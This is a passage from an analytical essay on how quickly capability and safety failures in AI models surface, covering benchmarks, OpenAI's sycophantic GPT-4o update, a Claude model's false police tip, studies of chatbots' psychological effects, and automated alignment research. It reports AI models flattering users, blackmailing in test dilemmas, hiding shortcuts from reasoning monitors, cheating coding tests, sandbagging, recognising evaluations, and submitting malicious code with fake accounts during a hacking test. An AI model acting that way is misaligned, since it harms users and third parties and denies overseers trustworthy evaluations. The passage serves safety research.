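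This evidence did require public release, because it came from developers using the tools for their own purposes. It also took about 15 months to appear. *The Customer Is the Builder* dates the arrival of coding agents to February 2025, and Demirer and colleagues' paper is dated 27 May 2026. Skilled reviewers could have judged the code much sooner, but they couldn't have predicted how many projects would reach a release or whether anyone would use them.

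### Are imperfect benchmarks good enough?

Arguably, none of this has held capabilities research back much. Companies have chosen training methods with the help of flawed benchmarks for years, and their models have improved very quickly. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index rose by 14 points per year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for non-reasoning models. The index consists of benchmarks, so its rise alone can't prove that models became more useful. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence because people compared the models' work with a professional's, and its best result rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

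The reply is also right that a researcher choosing between two versions of a model usually needs to know which is better, not how many clients would accept its work. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index gave wildly inflated scores but still ranked the models well. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and their automation rates were also about the same. A measure that is poor for forecasting AI's effect on jobs can still be good enough for deciding what to try next.

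But benchmarks sometimes also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the maintainers' decisions favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Arena voters ranked a version of Llama 4 Maverick above models that were probably more useful. Such errors are most likely when two models are close or when a developer has trained one of them for the test, and both are common in day-to-day model development.

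Benchmarks can also miss real improvements. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 barely improved on Opus 5.5 in some of Anthropic's published tests and did slightly worse in a few. But it scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. A team that had seen only the weaker results might have concluded that the new model wasn't worth releasing.

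It is also hard to tell how much of the progress came from benchmarks. Over the same period, companies spent far more on computing, had experts examine their models, and learned from live measures such as Cursor's. Nobody has compared a lab that uses benchmarks with an otherwise similar lab that doesn't. The pattern of progress does suggest that benchmarks had some influence. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Clearly defined tasks are the easiest to score, although they may also be easier for models to learn for other reasons.

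Fast benchmarks may become less useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When the best models failed almost everything on the Remote Labor Index, a crude judge could be adjusted to give roughly the right success rate. Once the models began to produce plausible work, the Center for AI Safety needed people who could open the files and find the errors.

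## How long do safety failures take to surface after release?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. This failure surfaced quickly, and OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of it. Other failures have taken months to surface, either because nobody was looking for them or because the harm develops slowly.

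### What OpenAI checked before the release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company prepared such updates. The company had released five major updates in the year since GPT-4o's launch, or about one every ten weeks. Staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model, and checked that model in four main ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
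|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in use | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

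OpenAI could block a release over a bad result on its safety evaluations. But these evaluations mostly covered deliberate misuse, and a sycophantic model can harm someone who only wants advice. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), mainly to track its overall progress, not to decide whether to launch. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

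### How a reward for popular answers changed the model

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several rewards, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these rewards determine what the model learns. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also gave the model more recent data and changed how it used its memory of past conversations.

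Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how separate tests could miss this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, the two answers earn

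candid: 0.8 − 0.3w  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once w is above one third. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size would also look harmless if staff tested it on its own. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer is ahead, 0.72 to 0.68.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the reward from clicks was too easy to optimise, since reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to improve whichever is easiest. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. The person who clicks in ChatGPT has nearly always written the prompt, whereas a paid annotator has less reason to reward praise for a stranger's business plan.

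### Good numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers who disliked the new model didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. Some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because its evaluations and user feedback were good, despite vague objections from a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

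Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. Lambert is more sympathetic. He says models that feel odd are common, and it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. A company that stopped a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would probably hold back some good models too.

The A/B test was deployment feedback, and it was misleading. A later experiment suggests why. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled versions of an AI, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They often said that it understood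 them best or was the easiest to talk to.

If ChatGPT's users felt the same way, a larger A/B test would have given OpenAI a more precise version of the same misleading answer.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored early use, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

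| Part of the delay | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs | Users receive sycophantic answers | Almost immediate |
| Someone notices | OpenAI recognises the problem on Sunday | About 3 days |
| Someone traces the cause | OpenAI publishes an early assessment on 2 May | 5 days after recognition |
| Someone fixes it | New instructions on Sunday night, then the old model | About 2 days |
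| Someone confirms the fix | The previous model was already familiar | Little extra time |

The three days run from the start of the rollout. Some people had already used the model in the A/B test, so the time from first use to recognition of the failure was longer.

OpenAI still had the old model, so it could stop the harm before it understood the cause. Reverting works well when a fault appears straight after an update, but less well when people discover the fault months later, after several more updates, and nobody knows which version was the last without it.

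Outsiders probably had more trouble tracing the problem, since OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. The company has since promised to explain even small updates. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launches, let some volunteers try models early, and treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a release.

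### Why this failure surfaced so quickly

Sycophancy affects both product quality and safety. It makes advice less useful, as when someone asks whether a contract has any problems and is praised for the question instead. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI linked to emotional over-reliance and risks to mental health. Sycophancy could also encourage someone to stop taking a medicine.

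Lambert wonders whether the new model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. If so, its average quality could have risen while it became more dangerous for some people. Before April, OpenAI had a formal way to block a model for safety but a much weaker process for judging its general behaviour, which mostly included sycophancy.

The failure was easier to find because it also made the product worse. Flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, and a reader could recognise it in a single answer. Regular users could also compare the answers with those they had received a week earlier. According to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so there could be many complaints even if only a tiny share of users were annoyed.

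Under these conditions, a safety failure can surface faster than a loss of capability. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse its unpopular change to Claude Code's default effort level, partly because the complaints looked like normal variation.

But people may have noticed the sycophancy mainly because it increased so suddenly. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering in each of ten updates, users would have had no sharp change to complain about. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly people detect a large change in behaviour than of how quickly they detect sycophancy.

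### A false tip to the police

A safety failure may draw no complaints if the people it affects don't know it happened. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model falsely claimed to recall seeing someone in the area at the time who matched the description.

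The failure surfaced after Haiku 4.5's release, but it came from Anthropic's own use of the model and not from deployment. No customer had asked for the tip. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms in general.

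Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Most of the 81-day delay passed before Anthropic noticed the failure. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website had marked the tip as spam, so detectives never received it. This kept the tip from misleading an investigation, but the people most likely to question it never saw it, whereas users do see a sycophantic chatbot's answers.

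Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other kinds of unintended action, such as bypassing limits on data access, and judges that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for this tip, but the outcome was partly luck. If the website had forwarded the message, detectives might have spent weeks looking for a nonexistent witness before Anthropic found the error.

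Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic's first remedy was simply to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company is also changing its training to make Claude less likely to bypass site limits, but it will take longer to confirm whether this works.

Good records can shorten this kind of delay only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in during testing in January 2026 that the company didn't identify until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out the relevant set.

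### Allegations of psychological harm

Some of the most serious alleged harms have reached the courts much later. Since 2025, families of ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot contributed to suicides.

The families will have to prove these claims, since filing a lawsuit doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused a death. Many people who consider suicide would have done so without a chatbot, so a court would have to separate the chatbot's contribution from everything else in a person's life.

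The suits began less than three years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but that interval doesn't measure the feedback delay. A parent might notice a change in a child within a week, while lawyers could need another year to collect evidence. Someone must have suspected harm by the time a suit was filed, but the filing date gives little information about when the harm began or whether the company already knew.

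### A three-week trial of sycophantic AI

Experiments can separate a chatbot's effect from other causes, but they have to last long enough for the effect to appear. Besides testing which AI people preferred, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, chosen to resemble the US population. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day about a personal matter, such as a relationship or a career decision. They answered questions after each conversation, each week, and at the end.

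People who used the sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people in the other AI groups did. They also felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks. But they ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral AI (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and they became almost as willing to seek personal advice from the AI as from friends and family.

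The difference in satisfaction is small, at 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered the measure only as exploratory, so the result needs replicating. They found no significant change in how much time people spent with others, so the trial doesn't show that sycophantic AI makes people withdraw. It also provides no evidence about severe harms such as suicide.

It does show that quick and slow signals can conflict. A company that rated the two versions by how people felt after each conversation would have chosen the sycophantic one. OpenAI admitted a similar mistake in its first statement on GPT-4o, saying it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use changes over time.

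A developer could run such a trial before releasing a model. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability requires about 390 people per group, which a large company could easily afford. Recruiting 39,000 per group would make the estimate more precise, but the trial would still take three weeks. A three-week trial would fit between OpenAI's 2025 updates, which came about ten weeks apart.

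### Harms that may take longer

Trials lasting months would be harder to fit in, and the longer studies so far are hard to interpret. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who remained more socially engaged with the chatbots tended to have lower well-being, and the researchers linked most of this to spending less time with other people in person.

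The study was observational, so unhappy people may simply have kept using chatbots more. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start, but they measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so it is hard to tell which changed first. They also lost 63% of the original participants. If the people whom chatbots harmed most were less likely to answer the follow-up, the study would understate the harm.

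*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people. The paper came out a month before the GPT-4o update. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum of five minutes, so loneliness could have been a cause of heavy use. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was responsible.

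In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the others and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they started using AI again.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than the 12-month study. But the participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up may expect to feel better. The effect was also small (a standardised coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03).

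Most participants (84.4%) said they mainly used AI for productivity. Some said that during the two weeks they asked other people for help they would normally have gotten from an AI. If the effect is real, ordinary users are unlikely to report it. Someone who gets help with a spreadsheet from ChatGPT has no reason to complain about the conversation they didn't have with a colleague, and the transcript would contain nothing wrong. A company could find this harm only by comparing groups of people over time.

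### An illustration of what more users can speed up

A larger user base shortens some of the delays before safety failures surface, but not others. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day.

Take a new version that people prefer to the old one by 52 to 48. The number of votes needed for an 80% chance of detecting this, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

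n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

Now take a dangerous failure that occurs in one conversation in a million. The number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million

A failure surfaces only if someone recognises it. If people recognise one occurrence in a thousand, the rate of recognised failures drops to one in a billion, and the chatbot needs 3 billion conversations. The table also includes a smaller service for comparison, and its figures are based on an assumed rate of one vote per thousand conversations.

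| What has to surface | Amount of evidence | 100 million conversations a day | 1 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 52 to 48 preference | 4,900 votes | Just over an hour | 5 days |
| A one-in-a-million failure, always recognised | 3 million conversations | 43 minutes | 3 days |
| The same failure, recognised once in 1,000 times | 3 billion conversations | 30 days | About 8 years |
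| A harm that takes six months to develop | A comparison of groups over time | At least 6 months | At least 6 months |

The dangerous failure would occur about 100 times a day on the larger service, or about 3,000 times in those 30 days. On the smaller service, it would occur about as many times over eight years. A larger audience therefore leads to earlier discovery but doesn't reduce the number of people who encounter the failure first. Better recognition would make discovery earlier and reduce that number. If people or monitoring software recognised one occurrence in 100, discovery on the larger service would take three days, during which the failure would occur about 300 times.

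A company may not believe a single report, which could be a hoax or a misunderstanding. If it waits for five recognised cases before acting, it needs about 92 days for a 95% chance of getting them, compared with 30 days for one. There can also be fewer reports than this arithmetic suggests, because users who wanted a harmful answer, such as help with a fraud, are unlikely to complain about getting it.

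When the harm takes six months to appear, a larger audience mainly exposes more people before anyone knows about it. The company could limit this by giving the new version to a small group first, but it would have to keep a comparable group on the old version for the full six months. If it released a major update every ten weeks, as OpenAI did, that period would include two or three updates, and even a clear difference between the groups might be hard to attribute to any one update.

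### Compared with measuring productivity

Researchers can also take months to measure how useful AI is. A year after METR began its productivity trials, it still had no reliable estimate of how much time the current tools saved. The study of GitHub developers by Demirer and colleagues appeared about 15 months after coding agents arrived. Both delays were longer than the 72 days Anthropic needed to find the police tip, and far longer than the three days OpenAI needed to recognise sycophancy.

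These delays are closer to the delays in studying psychological harm. Zhang and colleagues collected their data between September 2024 and May 2026 and published in September 2026. Part of their delay was unavoidable because they wanted to know what a year of use does to people, whereas METR was measuring an immediate effect. Some effects on productivity also develop slowly. For example, AI-written code may work for a year before someone has to change it and finds that nobody understands it.

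Researchers in both fields also need participants who will go without AI, and METR found that many developers refused. Zhao and colleagues found enough ChatGPT users who would stop for two weeks, but a trial of a harm that takes six months to appear might require participants to stop for that long.

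## Can safety research get fast and trustworthy feedback before release?

Harms that build up over months will always take months to study directly, but many safety failures happen within a single conversation. A model might lie, give in to a user who is wrong, or obey an instruction hidden in a web page. Researchers can count these failures in the lab and then try to reduce them, much as a capabilities team tries to raise a coding score.

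In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten alignment failures. The agents made progress on all ten within two days.

### Ten failures, two days each

The ten failures were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, reward hacking, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in a document) and jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because it is disguised). OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked an open model of two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

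Four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on each failure in parallel. An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and a separate program scored it. The five agents could see one another's scores and code.

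Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the GPUs. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, so the same money would buy 6.4 hours of human work.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 35%, but the geometric mean is 23%. The geometric mean falls to zero if the third benchmark doesn't improve at all. An agent therefore gains little by fixing a failure on only one benchmark.

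In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had offered ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat those ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They needed 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea improved safety and passed the capability check.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents kept the best of about 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that differed only because of noise, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

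### Tests the agents never saw

Chen and colleagues tested whether the gains were more than luck or overfitting by keeping one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. Each hidden benchmark covered the same kind of failure with different material. For prompt injection, for example, it replaced text problems with tasks for an agent using tools. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

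The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a new scenario and tries to provoke the failure. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The agents' methods did better than the baseline on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests mattered, because the gains didn't carry over when agents had only one benchmark to improve.

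The researchers measured losses in capability less carefully than gains in safety. A method failed the capability check only if its score on general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points, enough to be clearly outside the margin of error. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

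A monitor that read the records afterwards caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), though it may have missed other cases. None of the 39 became a reported method. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, as the agents in METR's speedrun tests had in effect done. In others, agents imitated a test's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

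In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used about 2,400 training examples, the early model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

So safety research can run on a cycle of an hour or two when the failure is known and someone has built tests for it. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to improve when nobody has thought of the failure. They also expect some failures to appear only during days of agentic work, and suggest that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. That conclusion is less certain, because week-long tasks also slow capability tests.

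### When training on the test hides the problem

A fast score is useful only if it reflects how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic found a clear case where it didn't. The company had tested its models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports several attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

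| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods score equally well in this table, though training on advice takes fewer resources. In separate automated audits, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. The advice data was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it.

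Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

Training on Arena questions raised the same doubt about capability scores. In both cases, the remedy is to keep some tests separate from training, which Anthropic could do without waiting for users. Skipping this step is riskier with safety scores than with capability scores, because a company may give a model with an inflated safety score access it shouldn't have.

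Separate tests help most when they differ substantially from each other. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical alignment fine-tuning and still adopt different values, depending on documents they trained on earlier. A model's good behaviour in the situations that training covers therefore doesn't establish how it will behave in others.

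### A penalty for being open

Many developers also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which can reveal problems that don't show in its final answer. This feedback is also fast, but training can make it unreliable.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

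A team that counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have reported a large improvement. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention avoided the penalty, much as Composer's broken tool calls had at Cursor. The model didn't need to plan to deceive anyone. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google found the discrepancy before release because it could compare what the model wrote with what it did. Researchers can make that comparison only when they have another way to recognise a shortcut. If the written reasoning is their only evidence, they can't tell the 61% fall from a real improvement.

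Written reasoning may also be losing some of its value for monitoring models that need less of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written steps to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes.

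### A model that suspects a test

In both cases, training on a signal made the signal worse. Evaluation awareness can mislead researchers even if they have never trained on the test. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes gives two analogies for the danger. The cyclist Lance Armstrong doped all along but seemed unusually clean while officials were catching his competitors, and an investigation did not establish his doping until more than five years after his last Tour de France win. In Shakespeare's play, King Lear divides his kingdom among daughters who flatter him until they have it. They have no reason to behave badly until they hold power, so even perfect surveillance beforehand would catch nothing. Karnofsky also compares safety research on capable systems to social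 science, where people may act differently because they know someone is studying them.

Suppose researchers run 1,000 tests, and in 960 of them the model mentions that it might be being tested. If it never misbehaves in those 960 and misbehaves in 5% of the other 40, the researchers see two failures, a rate of 0.2%. If the model is rarely suspicious in real use, its failure rate there could be close to 5%, or 25 times as high. The researchers could look only at the 40 tests without suspicion, but even if the model passed them all, they couldn't rule out a failure rate of 7% with 95% confidence. Those 40 tests may also be unusual, or the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

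A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore separates awareness from what it calls evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. An invariant model could recognise every test and still give trustworthy results.

Anthropic has tried to measure this by looking inside the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored that high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the score doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would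 otherwise accept, or it might only remark on the odd scenario.

### Awareness can also make behaviour worse

In July 2026, a model behaved badly during a test at AISI, whereas the usual worry is that models behave too well in tests. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

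AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

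A model that believes nothing is real can therefore behave recklessly or well. This makes it hard to correct a test score for awareness, because researchers may not know whether to raise or lower it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. That is sensible, particularly since Mythos 5 wrongly suspected that the people it attacked were not real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

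Newer models behaved better in this investigation, but that didn't show whether they were safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. Both organisations have a great deal of expertise, and they still disagreed after investigating the same behaviour for almost three months. By contrast, someone who doubts a NanoGPT speedrun record can re-run the code and find out within an hour.

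### Is this different from reward hacking?

Capability researchers can't assume that models respond honestly to their tests either. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from two developers on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

Researchers can fix a flawed coding test more easily than a flawed safety test. If a model passes a coding test by exploiting a loophole, they can close the loophole and write new problems. A model that can't program will fail a sound test even if it knows it is being tested. But a model that would misbehave under other conditions can pass any safety test it recognises, however strictly researchers grade its answers. They have to make the test hard to recognise or find evidence inside the model.

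An important exception is sandbagging: a model could deliberately do badly on a capability test, and evaluators would then underestimate it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its safety argument that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it seems. Sandbagging is mostly a problem for people who test for dangerous abilities, so it is also a safety problem. Teams that want a more capable model have some protection because their training rewards success.

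After release, programmers will usually notice if a model gives them code that doesn't run, but a model that misbehaves only when it has a rare opportunity may work well for millions of people before it does so. That possibility is currently more a reason for caution than a description of known models. Kutasov's results and Google's accident both have ordinary explanations in how training works, and the evidence on evaluation awareness doesn't establish that any current model is hiding a harmful aim.

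### Safety research that people judge badly

The difficulty discussed so far comes from how the model under test behaves. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that safety research could also go badly wrong because people are poor judges of some of the work, even if the AI agents doing it have no hidden aims.

A task is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. The two hard-to-supervise tasks that matter most for safety are deciding how much a proxy, such as a test of honesty, reveals about how a model will act in the world, and combining many such results into an overall estimate of the risk.

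The second task is difficult because pieces of evidence can share a weakness. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues an aim of its own. Ten papers then each halve the odds. If they are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 1,024 and the risk drops to about 0.01%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave. If the reviewer still sees a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing, the risk is

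0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.01% ≈ 1%

That is roughly 90 times the first estimate, although no paper contains a mistake. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change it.

Human researchers already have this problem, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make it worse. Copies of one model share blind spots. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. AI agents can also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. And they produce a lot of work, which pressures reviewers to hurry.

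Chen and colleagues avoided part of this by having people choose the benchmarks in advance, so that a program or a narrowly instructed judge could decide whether a method worked. But somebody still had to decide whether those benchmarks represented deception or power seeking well enough. Claude models also proposed the methods, approved the code, conducted the audits and graded them. The variety of tests gives some protection, since several benchmarks used simple scoring rules, but the tests provide less independent evidence than they might seem to.

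The main weakness of the argument is that Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often AI agents make such errors, or how many of them reviewers miss. They propose getting faster evidence by giving agents research problems that people have already solved but that the agents could not have read about. Researchers could then compare the agents' judgements with the known answers within days. Accurate judgements would make it more plausible that the agents can judge open problems, though these may differ from the solved ones in ways that matter.

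### Failures that nobody can learn from by trial

Other sciences have survived plenty of bad judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 changed their minds. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake because it harmed no one and they could always run another experiment.

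Some safety failures may leave no chance for another experiment. If a company concludes that a very powerful system is safe and the system then takes control away from people, the company learns that it was wrong but can't act on it. In terms of the five parts of a feedback delay, the failure occurs and people may notice it at once, but nobody can trace it, fix it or confirm the fix. Waiting longer or adding users doesn't help, because usable feedback is unavailable rather than slow.

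Researchers have to rely on substitutes, and the two remaining problems in Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay concern how good these can be. One is that studying today's systems to learn about future ones is like studying mice to learn about human medicine. When Karnofsky wrote, hardly any AI systems deceived their supervisors. Researchers now have real cases of deception to examine, such as Mythos 5's, so the substitutes have improved. The other problem, which better examples from current models don't remove, is that systems far more capable than people might fail in ways that nothing before them did. Karnofsky likens this to first contact with extraterrestrials.

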